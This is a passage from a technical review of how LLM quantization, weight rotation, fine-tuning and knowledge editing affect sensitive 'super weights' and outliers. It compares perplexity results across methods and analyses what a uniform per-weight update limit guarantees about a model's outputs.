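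To protect only the massive activation, Yu and colleagues replaced it with the median value, rounded the other activations to 8 bits, and then restored the original value. On three Llama models, this achieved 71 to 83 percent of the improvement from SmoothQuant, a method that rescales every coordinate using sample text. The table instead compares the improvement with the total damage from rounding, measured on Wikipedia text.

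| Model | Unrounded perplexity | 8-bit weights and activations | Massive activation restored | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

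Yu and colleagues suggest that in Mistral-7B, the learned scaling factors in normalization already shrink the massive activation before rounding. In the other models, the benefit probably comes mostly from a finer rounding step for the remaining coordinates, since rounding barely changes the largest value.

### From 4 bits to 3

Most models tolerate simple rounding of their weights to 4 bits but not to 3. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, tested this on the OPT and BLOOM model families, and Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, tested it on LLaMA. Both studies used one set of levels for each row of a matrix and left activations unrounded. These are perplexities on Wikipedia text:

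| Model | Unrounded | 4 bits, simple rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, simple rounding | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 6.29 | 5.94 | 25.61 | 7.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 | 5,800 | 14.86 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | 6,100 | 14.16 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 571 | 8.64 |

Quantizing OPT-66B to 4 bits already damages it badly. Frantar and colleagues found many dead units in its early layers, which may explain the damage.

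GPTQ uses the same levels as simple rounding but corrects errors as it goes. It works on one matrix at a time and tries to keep the matrix's outputs on sample text close to the original ones. After rounding one column of weights, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible. If two inputs are nearly always equal, for instance, the output depends only on the sum of their weights, so lowering the second weight by 0.05 makes up for rounding the first one up by 0.05. The general correction for the remaining weights in a row is

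δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

where w_q is the weight being rounded and H = 2XXᵀ is the curvature of the squared output error, computed from the inputs X. This extends the approach of Hassibi and Stork, who took interactions between weights into account when deleting them.

GPTQ shifts weights before rounding them, so a weight can end up more than half a quantization step from its original value. Simple rounding never moves a weight that far. Yet OPT-175B has a perplexity of 8.68 after GPTQ and 7,300 after simple rounding, so the combined effect of the changes evidently matters more than the size of each one.

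Outliers also cause much of the 3-bit collapse by making the rounding step coarser for the weights that share it. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded weights to 3 bits in groups of 128, with a separate step for each group. Without error correction, OPT-6.7B had a perplexity of 23.54 instead of 5,800. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.66, compared with 542 when Kim and colleagues used one step per row.

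At 2 bits, small groups are no longer enough to preserve performance. Simple rounding in groups of 64 raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B from 12.47 to 193,210, and GPTQ still raised it to 28.15. Larger models tolerate 2 bits better. With GPTQ and groups of 128, OPT-175B reached 9.58.

### Which columns need more precision?

Experiments by Lin and colleagues also show that the same kind of rounding error does far more damage in some weights than in others. The researchers rounded OPT models to 3 bits in groups of 128 but left 1 percent of the columns in 16 bits. They chose these columns by the size of their inputs, by the size of their weights, or at random.

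| Perplexity | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |
| All columns rounded | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
| 1% protected, largest inputs | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| 1% protected, largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% protected, random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |

In OPT-6.7B, protecting the columns with the largest inputs removed 96 percent of the perplexity that quantization added, while protecting those with the largest weights removed only 9 percent. In OPT-13B, protecting just 0.1 percent of columns by input size lowered perplexity to 10.51, but protecting 3 percent by weight size raised it to 54.49. This is some of the best evidence that weights differ greatly in their sensitivity to changes well short of deletion. It also fits the formula ε·x for the effect of moving a weight by ε, where x is the input to that weight.

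Lee, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *OWQ*, derive a score for each column from the same idea:

sensitivity_j = λ_j · ‖ΔW_:,j‖²

Here λ_j is the curvature for input j, and ΔW_:,j is the column's rounding error. The curvature is proportional to the sum of the input's squared values over the sample text. This score resembles the pruning score that Sun and colleagues used, with the rounding error in place of the whole weight. OWQ keeps the highest-scoring columns in 16 bits and applies GPTQ to the rest. The protected columns add about 0.3 percent to storage, and the resulting 3.1-bit models perform about as well as 4-bit models from GPTQ alone.

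Lee and colleagues also tested clipping extreme weights before rounding, which narrows the range and makes the rounding step finer for the other weights. Clipping lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 12.14 to 11.21 when the sensitive columns were exempt, but raised it from 12.88 to 48.26 when no columns were exempt. The researchers attribute the increase to sensitive columns in the attention blocks that contain exceptionally large weights. Clipping some outliers therefore harms the model, although clipping can change a weight much more than rounding does.

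Keeping a few columns in 16 bits is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects them by scaling instead. It multiplies a column's weights by a factor s and divides the matching input x by s, which leaves the unrounded output unchanged. If Δ is the step size and r is the rounding error in steps, the output error changes from Δ·r·x to Δ′·r·x/s. If the scaled weights do not become the largest in their groups, the new step size Δ′ equals Δ, and the error falls by a factor of s.

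Doubling the weights in 1 percent of OPT-6.7B's columns before quantization lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, close to the 11.39 from storing them exactly. Quadrupling them was slightly worse, at 12.36, because it changed the quantization step in 21 percent of groups and increased the errors of other weights. AWQ therefore uses the average size of each input to search for scaling factors that balance smaller errors in the scaled-up weights against larger errors in the others.

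Even errors much smaller than those at 3 bits can matter in the most sensitive columns. *MXSens* (2026) reports a test on Llama-2-7B in which the 32 most sensitive columns of each matrix were stored in 6 bits and the rest in 4. Gradually raising the sensitive columns to 8 bits cut the increase in perplexity from 0.5 to 0.3 and added only about 0.005 bits per weight on average.

### Sensitive weights outside the sensitive columns

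Input size does not identify every weight that needs protection. Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, scored individual weights by the output error that remains after the other weights in the row have compensated as well as they can:

s_ij = (w_ij − quant(w_ij))² / (2[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj)

In some matrices, 1 percent of the weights caused more than 75 percent of the total quantization error. In LLaMA-65B, some sensitive weights formed columns, rows, and bands matching particular attention heads, and others were scattered individually. Keeping individual weights in 16 bits lowered perplexity faster than keeping whole rows or columns, even counting the memory needed to record their positions.

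The sensitive rows are probably another case of a large weight increasing the rounding errors of its neighbors. The denominator in the formula depends only on the column, so a row can stand out only if its rounding errors are unusually large. Each row in this test had its own rounding step, which a single large weight could have widened.

In the SpQR study, the unrounded LLaMA-7B model had a perplexity of 5.68. Simple 4-bit rounding raised it to 6.43, and GPTQ raised it to 6.13. SpQR, which stored about 1 percent of the weights separately, raised it to 5.87 at an average of 3.94 bits per weight.

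SqueezeLLM separates sensitivity from size more clearly. Kim and colleagues estimate each weight's curvature from its average squared gradient over sample text. Unlike the scores in AWQ, OWQ and SpQR, this estimate accounts for how much each output affects the final loss. At 3 bits, the method groups each row's weights into eight clusters and gives each cluster one value, which lies closer to the most sensitive weights, so the levels are unevenly spaced. It can also store two small sets of weights exactly: the 0.05 percent with the highest estimated curvature and the 0.4 percent with the most extreme values.

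The researchers compared this with clustering that ignores sensitivity. The table shows the perplexity of 3-bit LLaMA-7B on web text. For reference, the unrounded model has a perplexity of 7.08, and rounding to evenly spaced levels raises it to 28.26.

| Weights stored exactly | Clustering ignores sensitivity | Clustering uses sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.08 | 7.75 |
| 0.05% | 8.10 | 7.67 |
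| 0.45% | 7.61 | 7.56 |

When no weights are stored exactly, knowing which ones are sensitive makes a very large difference. Once 0.45 percent are stored exactly, treating all the others as equally sensitive raises perplexity by only 0.05. This suggests that most of the differences in sensitivity that matter for rounding errors are in a very small fraction of the weights, although that fraction is still about 30 million weights in this model.

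The pattern is even stronger at 2 bits. With no weights stored exactly, the method gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity of 61.25. Storing 0.1 percent exactly lowered it to 7.91.

### Super weights in quantized models

Yu and colleagues conclude that two of these methods, AWQ and SqueezeLLM, work partly by protecting super weights. In Llama-7B, AWQ multiplies the super weight by 12, and SqueezeLLM always stores it exactly. Their conclusion is plausible, but AWQ applies the same factor to every weight in the column and bases it on the input, so the factor does not measure the importance of that one weight. The 0.05 percent of weights that SqueezeLLM treats as most sensitive includes more than three million weights, so inclusion in that group alone is weak evidence that the super weight is special.

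Another method protects only the super weight. It clips extreme weights, rounds everything to 4 bits, and then restores the super weight's original value. Simple rounding becomes less accurate as blocks grow, because each outlier affects more neighbors. In Llama-7B, mean accuracy was 70.1 percent before rounding, 69.6 percent after simple rounding with blocks of 8 by 8 weights, and 66.2 percent with blocks of 64 by 64. Accuracy fell noticeably less as blocks grew when extreme weights were clipped and the super weight was restored. This experiment shows that a model can withstand clipping many of its outliers if the super weight keeps its value.

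Ren and colleagues measured how much compressing a single column of weights contributed to the model's loss. Their method, Seed-Q, builds each block of eight weights from pseudo-random numbers and a few stored coefficients. When every block of Llama-2-7B had the same 4-bit budget, compression raised the loss by 0.067. One column containing a super weight accounted for 0.020 of this increase, or 30 percent, even though it holds only about 4,000 of the model's 7 billion weights.

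The compression reproduced the super weight but introduced small errors in near-zero weights stored in the same block. The column's enormous input amplified those errors, so Seed-Q stores four such columns in 16 bits. This suggests that a limit on updates should also cover the small weights that share a super weight's input.

### Accuracy in 2026

Quantizing weights to 4 bits still raises perplexity only slightly. Seed-Q, which chooses the precision of each block without sample text, raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 5.68 and that of Llama-2-13B from 4.88 to 5.06 at exactly 4 bits per weight. AWQ, which uses sample text and stores slightly more than 4 bits per weight, had reached lower perplexities of 5.60 and 4.97 in 2023. *G2PTQ* (2026) describes GPTQ and its variants as still the de facto standard.

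Results at 3 bits vary more. Conzelmann and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its performance on school mathematics when quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, but LLaDA-8B was barely affected. The results above suggest that simple rounding usually causes collapse at 3 bits if each row of weights has a single step size, and at 2 bits even if each small group of weights has its own. Better methods can prevent the collapse, but a model that still predicts text fairly well may have lost much of its ability to reason.

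### Rotating the outliers away

Some of the unevenness depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. A rotation changes a vector's coordinates without changing its length. For example, one rotation turns (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50). The outlier disappears, but the opposite rotation recovers the original vector exactly.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a whole language model. It first merges the learned scaling factors of each normalization step into the next weight matrices. The remaining normalization only divides a vector by its length, so rotating before it gives the same result as rotating after it. QuaRot then multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse rotation. This rotates the entire stream without changing the model's predictions.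 The rotation is a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so it spreads any single large value evenly over all the coordinates.

A second rotation spreads out the large inputs to the down projection. The model applies this rotation to the input during each computation, and the stored weight matrix includes the opposite rotation. With these changes, Ashkboos and colleagues could store weights, activations and the attention block's saved keys and values in 4 bits, with no coordinates in higher precision. Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tests. With 6 or 8 bits, simple rounding caused no measurable loss.

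*DFRot* (2024) contrasts rotation with scaling methods such as SmoothQuant, which only move outliers from the activations to the weights. But some rotations work better than others. *SpinQuant* (2024) describes a test of 100 randomly rotated versions of Llama-2-7B, which all compute the same function before rounding. After weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, the best version was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Random Hadamard rotations did better on average, but their accuracy still differed by up to 6 points, so SpinQuant uses training to find a good rotation.

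Rotation should also remove super weights, meaning single entries that are critical to the model. Llama-7B's super weight is in a down projection with about 45 million weights. Rotating both the inputs and the outputs of that projection would spread the super weight over all of them, adding only about 1/6,700 of its value to each, so deleting any one entry should do little harm. The model would still rely on the same computation, so whether it has a super weight depends partly on how its developers store it.

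Rotation can increase the worst-case output change under a uniform limit on weight changes. If every weight in a row may move by up to ε, the input (100, 0, 0, 0) allows the output to change by at most 100ε, while the rotated input (50, 50, 50, 50) allows a change of 200ε. Spreading a single spike evenly across n inputs multiplies the worst case by √n. Rotation still helps rounding because it makes the rounding step smaller and because rounding errors rarely all push the output in the same direction.

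### Rounding errors have no objective

Training, unlike rounding, can make many small changes push in the same direction. For example, an output might have 4,096 inputs of magnitude 1, with each weight allowed to move by up to δ. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −δ and δ, they mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 37δ. If every weight moves by δ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 4,096δ, about 110 times as much.

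Gradient descent changes weights together in this way to lower the loss on new data. This need not harm anything else the model does, but coordinated changes could be harmful if the data or the objective favored them. GPTQ shows how well coordinated changes can preserve a model's outputs when they are chosen to do so.

The theory behind many quantization methods also leaves out the gradient, which training updates follow. GPTQ and SqueezeLLM assume that training has finished and the gradient is close to zero, so only curvature matters. *G2PTQ* treats this assumption as a limitation even for compression, and adds the gradient back. The assumption is usually wrong for an online update, because new data that the model can learn from produce a gradient.

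Most of these studies also measure only perplexity and accuracy on standard tests. Frantar and colleagues call for research on how compression affects other properties, especially bias. A model could keep its perplexity after an update and still become more willing to help with a dangerous request. Good scores after 4-bit rounding therefore do not show that a model would remain safe after an update that moved each weight by the same amount or less.

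## Is a small change to an outlier weight harmful?

Quantization changes almost every weight but usually leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged, so it provides little evidence about small changes to outliers. Deleting an outlier changes it by 100 percent of its size, while an online update usually changes a weight by much less. Only a few experiments have tried intermediate changes.

### Scaling super weights up and down

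Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of several models by factors from 0 to 3 and measured mean accuracy on their seven sets of questions. A factor of 0 deletes the super weights, which leaves accuracy near guessing, and a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged. For each model, some factor above 1 raised accuracy slightly. They also amplified the super weights of Llama models that they had rounded to 4 bits in blocks of 64 by 64 weights.

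| Model | Original | Amplified | Original, 4 bits | Amplified, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 70.51% | 66.19% | 67.54% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.49% | 71.86% | 72.07% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 75.33% | 73.88% | 74.04% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% | – | – |

Most of these gains are too small to show that amplification helps. For each model, Yu and colleagues chose the factor with the highest mean accuracy on the same tests they used to measure the gains. The best of several nearly equal scores will often be slightly above the original by chance. The unrounded Llama-7B's largest gain on any test was 1.1 points on Winogrande, about 14 of 1,267 questions.

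A model can tolerate some increase in a weight even if deleting that weight would make the model fail. Normalization may explain why. Suppose a massive activation has a value of 1,000, and the other coordinates of the same token's vector have a combined length of 100. After normalization, the other coordinates make up about 10 percent of the vector's length. Doubling the massive activation lowers this to 5 percent. Cutting it by 75 percent, as deleting the super weight does in Llama-7B, raises it to 37 percent. Deleting the weight therefore changes the input to later layers much more than doubling the activation does.

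However, mean accuracy on mostly multiple-choice questions is a crude measure. OLMo-7B still answered most ARC-Easy questions correctly after a deletion that ruined its text prediction. Measuring perplexity after changing an outlier weight by 1 or 10 percent in each direction would be more useful for setting a limit on updates.

### Why a large input should make a weight sensitive

Subramanian and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect even small changes to super weights to matter more than equally small changes to other weights. If a weight's input is M times the typical input, its gradient is M times that of the other weights in its row, and its curvature is M² times theirs.

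The researchers conclude that a suitable training method would protect super weights automatically, without explicitly freezing them. Some methods divide the gradient by the curvature to decide how far to move each weight. A super weight's input is M times larger than that of a typical weight in its row, so its gradient is M times larger and its curvature is M² times larger. The super weight would therefore move only M/M² = 1/M as far, and both weights would change the output by the same amount.

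But this protection depends on the training method. Subramanian and colleagues used a variant of Adam, which they acknowledge moves weights by nearly equal distances. They argue that the high curvature still penalizes large steps, but that penalty can only discourage such steps during training, not prevent them.

### Moving single weights by 0.0001

The same researchers tested the argument on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small 24-layer model. They first measured M. In most layers, the large inputs averaged 5 to 10 times the typical one, but in three layers they averaged 40 to 52 times, and individual values reached 233 times. They then compared super-weight candidates with randomly chosen weights from the same matrices. In one test, they moved each weight by 0.0001 and recorded the change in loss. In another, they estimated curvature from the loss at three nearby values of the weight.

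The table gives the ratio of the candidate's result to the random weight's. The expected values assume an M of 5 to 10. For the first row, they also assume that the change in loss comes mainly from the gradient, which is likely for such a small step.

| Ratio of candidate to random weight | Expected | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss after a step of 0.0001 | 5 to 10 | 3.39 | 1.09 | 72 |
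| Curvature | 25 to 100 | 2.48 | 0.86 | 74.5 |

Subramanian and colleagues describe the candidates as 3 to 72 times more sensitive than random weights, but those figures are the mean and the maximum. A typical candidate was about as sensitive as a random weight. The median ratio between the two was 1.09 for the effect on the loss and 0.86 for curvature. A few very sensitive candidates account for the higher means.

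These medians do not refute the M² argument, because the experiment does not match the argument's assumptions. The argument compares weights in the same row, but a random weight from the same matrix is usually in a different row, whose output may affect the loss more or less. The candidates' inputs may also have been of ordinary size. The researchers measured M for the largest inputs in each layer, and that amplification applies to a candidate only if it multiplies one of those inputs.

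Rounding errors could also have pushed the medians towards one. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 3, a plausible value for the loss, are about 0.0000002 apart. The curvature estimate subtracts nearly equal losses and divides the result by the square of the step. With a step of 0.0001, an error of 0.0000002 in the loss becomes an error of about 20 in the curvature. If such errors dominated both estimates, their ratio would scatter around one regardless of the true curvatures. Subramanian and colleagues cite noise as one reason for the low ratios.

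They also did not delete the candidates, so nobody knows whether any of them is a super weight. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the candidates they chose by size were dispensable. Repeating the test on the two published super weights of OLMo-1B, with random weights from row 1764 for comparison, would be much more convincing.

A test that records only the loss may also miss changes in what a model writes. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) perturbed the weights of a partly trained 77-million-parameter model by only 0.00001, then trained the original and perturbed versions for 200 more steps on identical text. The loss stayed almost the same, but the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7 percent of the time. The versions stayed much closer together when the perturbed checkpoint came from 2,000 steps later, and in a model with 1.5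 billion parameters they disagreed only 2.3 percent of the time. The study perturbed whole models rather than single outliers, but it shows that further training can amplify a tiny change without a visible effect on the loss.

### Training only the selected weights

Subramanian and colleagues made larger changes in their main experiments. They trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions, updating only the weights they had identified as super weights. In some runs, they also trained the entries next to each of these weights in the matrix.

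For comparison, they trained randomly chosen weights in the down projections, and also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With r = 8, LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million entries. The product BA can still change every entry, but not each one independently.

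| Trained weights | Trained numbers in OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Selected | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Selected | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Selected and adjacent | About 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random, in down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | – |
| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |
| LoRA on down projections | 1.3 million | 68.77% | – |

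Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so training even 100 selected weights destroyed the models' ability to answer these questions. Training 4,096 random weights did no such damage, so the small number of trained weights does not by itself explain the loss.

It is less clear which weights caused the collapse. According to the methods section, the weights were chosen by size from all the matrices, but according to the discussion of limitations, the training coordinates came from Yu and colleagues, who use activation spikes to find super weights. Their directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so it cannot have supplied hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Most of the selected weights were probably large but not super weights, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of any super weights that were also selected.

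The changes were also moderate rather than small. The selected weights in OLMo-1B moved by 8.19 percent on average and by up to 31 percent. Their average size was 0.206, so a typical change was roughly 0.017, about 170 times the step in the Qwen test. Many weights moved at once. The collapse shows that moderate changes to a group of large weights can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that a small change to one super weight is.

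A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. All the training runs used a rate of 0.0001, and in one of them the loss rose from 2 to 202, a sign that the steps were too large. With Adam, the random weights probably moved about as far as the outliers, which would be a much larger change relative to their size. If so, the comparison is evidence that equal movements can have very unequal effects. Measuring how far the random weights moved would test this.

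The random control used a single seed, meaning one random choice of weights and one training run, so its gain of 3.5 points over the untrained model is uncertain. Two LoRA results in the paper differ by more than that: LoRA scored 66.88 percent in the main comparison but averaged 62.90 percent over ten seeds elsewhere in the paper. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between training random weights and training selected ones.

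The paper also reports that direct training changed the super weights 55 times as much as LoRA did, 8.19 percent compared with 0.15 percent. This comparison is invalid because the two figures describe different weights. The super weights are in the down projections, which that version of LoRA did not change, so the LoRA figure comes from entries with the same row and column numbers in the attention matrices. Some super weights have no such entry. For example, one of OLMo-1B's published super weights is in column 8041, but the model's attention matrices have only 2,048 columns.

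The same mismatch affects a test in which the researchers froze the matching attention entries and found no effect. No super weight could change in that test with or without the freeze, so it does not show that freezing super weights is unnecessary. The run with LoRA on the down projections is more relevant because it could change the super weights along with the weights around them, and accuracy rose by 8 points. Measuring how far the super weights moved in that run would show whether the model still worked well after they changed or whether they had barely changed.

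### Sensitive weights can still be trainable

Another study found that the weights most sensitive to random changes were the best ones to train. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, start with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple mappings:

W = Σ_i σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

Each mapping takes the component of the input in direction v_i, scales it by σ_i, and produces an output in direction u_i. The researchers keep only the strongest mappings, add them up, and select the positions where the resulting matrix has its largest entries. They call the original weights at these positions principal weights.

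They then added random noise with a fixed scale of 0.01 to different sets of weights in LLaMA-2-7B. Adding it to principal weights greatly increased perplexity, and as they perturbed more of them, the probability of "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of" fell to zero. The same noise had little effect when added to weights selected in other ways. This is direct evidence that changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage depending on which weights they affect, even when the changes fall well short of deletion.

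Yet training only the top 5 percent of principal weights gave better results than training the whole model. On arithmetic, LLaMA-2-7B reached 73.7 percent accuracy rather than 72.8, and LLaMA-3-8B reached 81.8 percent rather than 80.2. Weights that are sensitive to noise can therefore still be trained. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and changing a sensitive weight can have a large useful effect as well as a large harmful one. The 5 percent also includes far more weights than Subramanian and colleagues trained, so the changes could compensate for one another.

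The sensitive part of a matrix may be a direction rather than a set of entries. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the mappings in LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward matrices into ten groups of equal total strength, ordered from the strongest mappings to the weakest. They then added random changes of equal total size, affecting only the input directions of one group at a time. Changes to the first two groups sharply reduced scores on language-understanding tests, while changes to the last three had little effect. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the strongest groups contain fewer mappings and the same total change is more concentrated in them.

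Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, found that weights with small gradients or sizes may allow larger steps. They trained equally many weights from different sets on arithmetic problems and reported the best learning rate they tried for each:

| Trained weights | Best learning rate | Llama-3.2-1B accuracy | Llama-3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6% | 23.1% |
| Largest gradients | 0.0001 | 45.8% | 76.3% |
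| Random | 0.001 | 54.1% | 77.8% |
| Smallest weights | 0.001 | 59.3% | 79.0% |

The high-gradient weights worked best with a learning rate ten times lower, which would be expected if they are more sensitive. But training them still greatly improved both models. Each result comes from a single seed, and the researchers only suggest that small weights may have succeeded because they tolerate large steps better.

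### Ordinary fine-tuning

Developers routinely change all of a model's weights without breaking it. After developers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the super weights were still in the same positions. Oh and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct still depends on the gate and up-projection rows that produce its largest activations. When they set five of these rows to zero in each matrix, the model only repeated the user's prompt.

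Fine-tuned models show that some updates are harmless, but not how far their critical weights can safely move. Fine-tuning may have barely changed those weights, or it may have adjusted other weights to compensate. Developers have published both the original and fine-tuned versions, so anyone can check the first possibility by comparing the super weight's value in each.

Oh and colleagues also found that temporarily removing weights from these rows during fine-tuning can help. Their method, MacDrop, trains a small set of added weights while randomly setting many of the original weights in the rows to zero. It zeroes fewer as training proceeds and restores them all by the end. This generally improved performance on later tests.

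### One edit that collapses a model

Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact, sometimes does much more damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used an editing method called ROME to make models treat thousands of false statements as true. Each edit changed one statement and started from the original weights. A single edit raised perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B, or at most 0.4 percent of the data set's 21,919 statements for each model. The worst edit raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000.

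ROME edits one down projection. It treats the input for the subject of a fact as a key k and looks for a new output v* that will make the model state the new fact. It then adds this matrix to the original weights W:

Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Δ by k gives v* − Wk, the change needed to turn the old output, Wk, into the new one, v*. But if the denominator is close to zero, Δ becomes very large.

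The same group traced the collapses to this denominator in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The software mixed two kinds of key. One was an average over texts in which random words preceded the subject, and the other came from the subject alone. The two were usually similar, but not when the subject was the first token. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the cases that collapsed and 9.60 in normal ones. The numerator was twice as large in the collapsed cases, so the change to the weights was roughly 500 times larger. Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity below 71 even in the cases that had collapsed.

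The collapses in Llama-2-7B may have a similar cause. This model puts a special token before the text, so the subject is never first, and the collapses followed the usual pattern only when the researchers removed that token. But the 21 problematic subjects all end in a period, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr." Yang and colleagues did not explain these cases. Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the first period as well as the first token, and the subject's period is the first only if no earlier text contains one. An earlier period may therefore take the massive activation away from the subject, which would make its key very different from the key it has when it stands alone.

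*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the collapse by editing GPT-2-XL to place China in Antarctica. Perplexity rose fiftyfold, and the size of the weight change was about three orders of magnitude outside its normal range. Two other edits, whose subjects were not single tokens at the start of the text, did not cause this damage.

These single-edit collapses involved huge changes to the weights, so they are not evidence that small weight changes cause collapse. People sometimes describe them as the result of small updates because each edit changes only one fact, but the cases show that the size of a change in knowledge is a poor guide to the size of the change in weights.

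### Many small edits

Small changes can become harmful when they accumulate. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes sudden collapses during a series of edits to individual "disabling edits", but models can also deteriorate gradually. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked Llama3-8B through thousands of edits. The overall size of the edited matrices grew with every edit, reaching more than ten times the original with MEMIT, a method for editing several layers, and twice the original with AlphaEdit, a newer method.

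Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in rounds of 100. Performance was stable at first, deteriorated rapidly after the tenth round, and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. The strongest input and output directions of the edited matrices gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. When the researchers removed the parts of each update that affected these directions, models kept more of their general abilities over long series of edits. This suggests that the damage depended on which directions the edits affected, and not only on the total size of the changes.

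Yang and colleagues also tested a form of fine-tuning that sets the same maximum change for every weight, but this did not prevent collapse either. After 107 ordinary edits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity had risen from 37 to 2,170, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage had fallen from 68 percent to almost zero. ROME made the same edits with almost no increase in perplexity. The limit may have been too loose. Also, if each edit measures the limit from the latest weights, 107 edits can move a weight up to 107 times the limit from its original value.

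## What does one limit for every parameter guarantee?

A uniform limit says how far each weight may move, but an overseer cares about the model's outputs. For a single matrix, the two are easy to connect. If the weights in row j change by ΔW_jk, output j changes by

Δy_j = Σ_k ΔW_jk·x_k

With every change held to at most ε, no term can exceed ε·|x_k|, so

|Δy_j| ≤ ε·Σ_k |x_k|

This output bound is exact because an update can reach it by raising every weight with a positive input by ε and lowering every weight with a negative input by ε. Each output has its own row of weights, so one update can push all of the matrix's outputs to the bound.

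The bound depends on the inputs, so a guarantee for every possible text requires a limit on the sum of their absolute values. Normalization provides this limit for most matrices, including the gate and up projections. A normalized vector with n coordinates has length √n, so its absolute values sum to at most n. If n is 4,096 and ε is 0.001, no output of such a matrix can change by more than 4.1 on any text, ignoring normalization's learned scaling factors. The sum reaches 4,096 only if all the coordinates have the same magnitude, and falls to 64 if a single massive activation accounts for the whole length. The down projection has no comparable limit, because its input is a product of two other outputs and can become very large.

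### The worst case and the typical case

To see how much an outlier matters, take one output of a down projection with 11,008 inputs, the number in Llama-7B. The values here are illustrative: one input is 100, the other 11,007 are 0.1, and ε is 0.001. The largest possible change is

0.001 × (11,007 × 0.1 + 100) ≈ 1.20

The outlier supplies 0.1 of this, or 8 percent.

Now let each weight move up or down by 0.001 at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by about one standard deviation:

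0.001 × √(11,007 × 0.1² + 100²) ≈ 0.10

The outlier now accounts for 99 percent of the variance. It is a thousand times larger than an ordinary input, so it adds as much as a thousand ordinary inputs to the sum of magnitudes, which determines the worst case, and as much as a million to the sum of squares, which determines the typical change. The 11,007 ordinary inputs therefore make up most of the first sum but little of the second. Freezing the outlier's weight would lower the typical change from 0.10 to 0.01, but the worst case only from 1.20 to 1.10.

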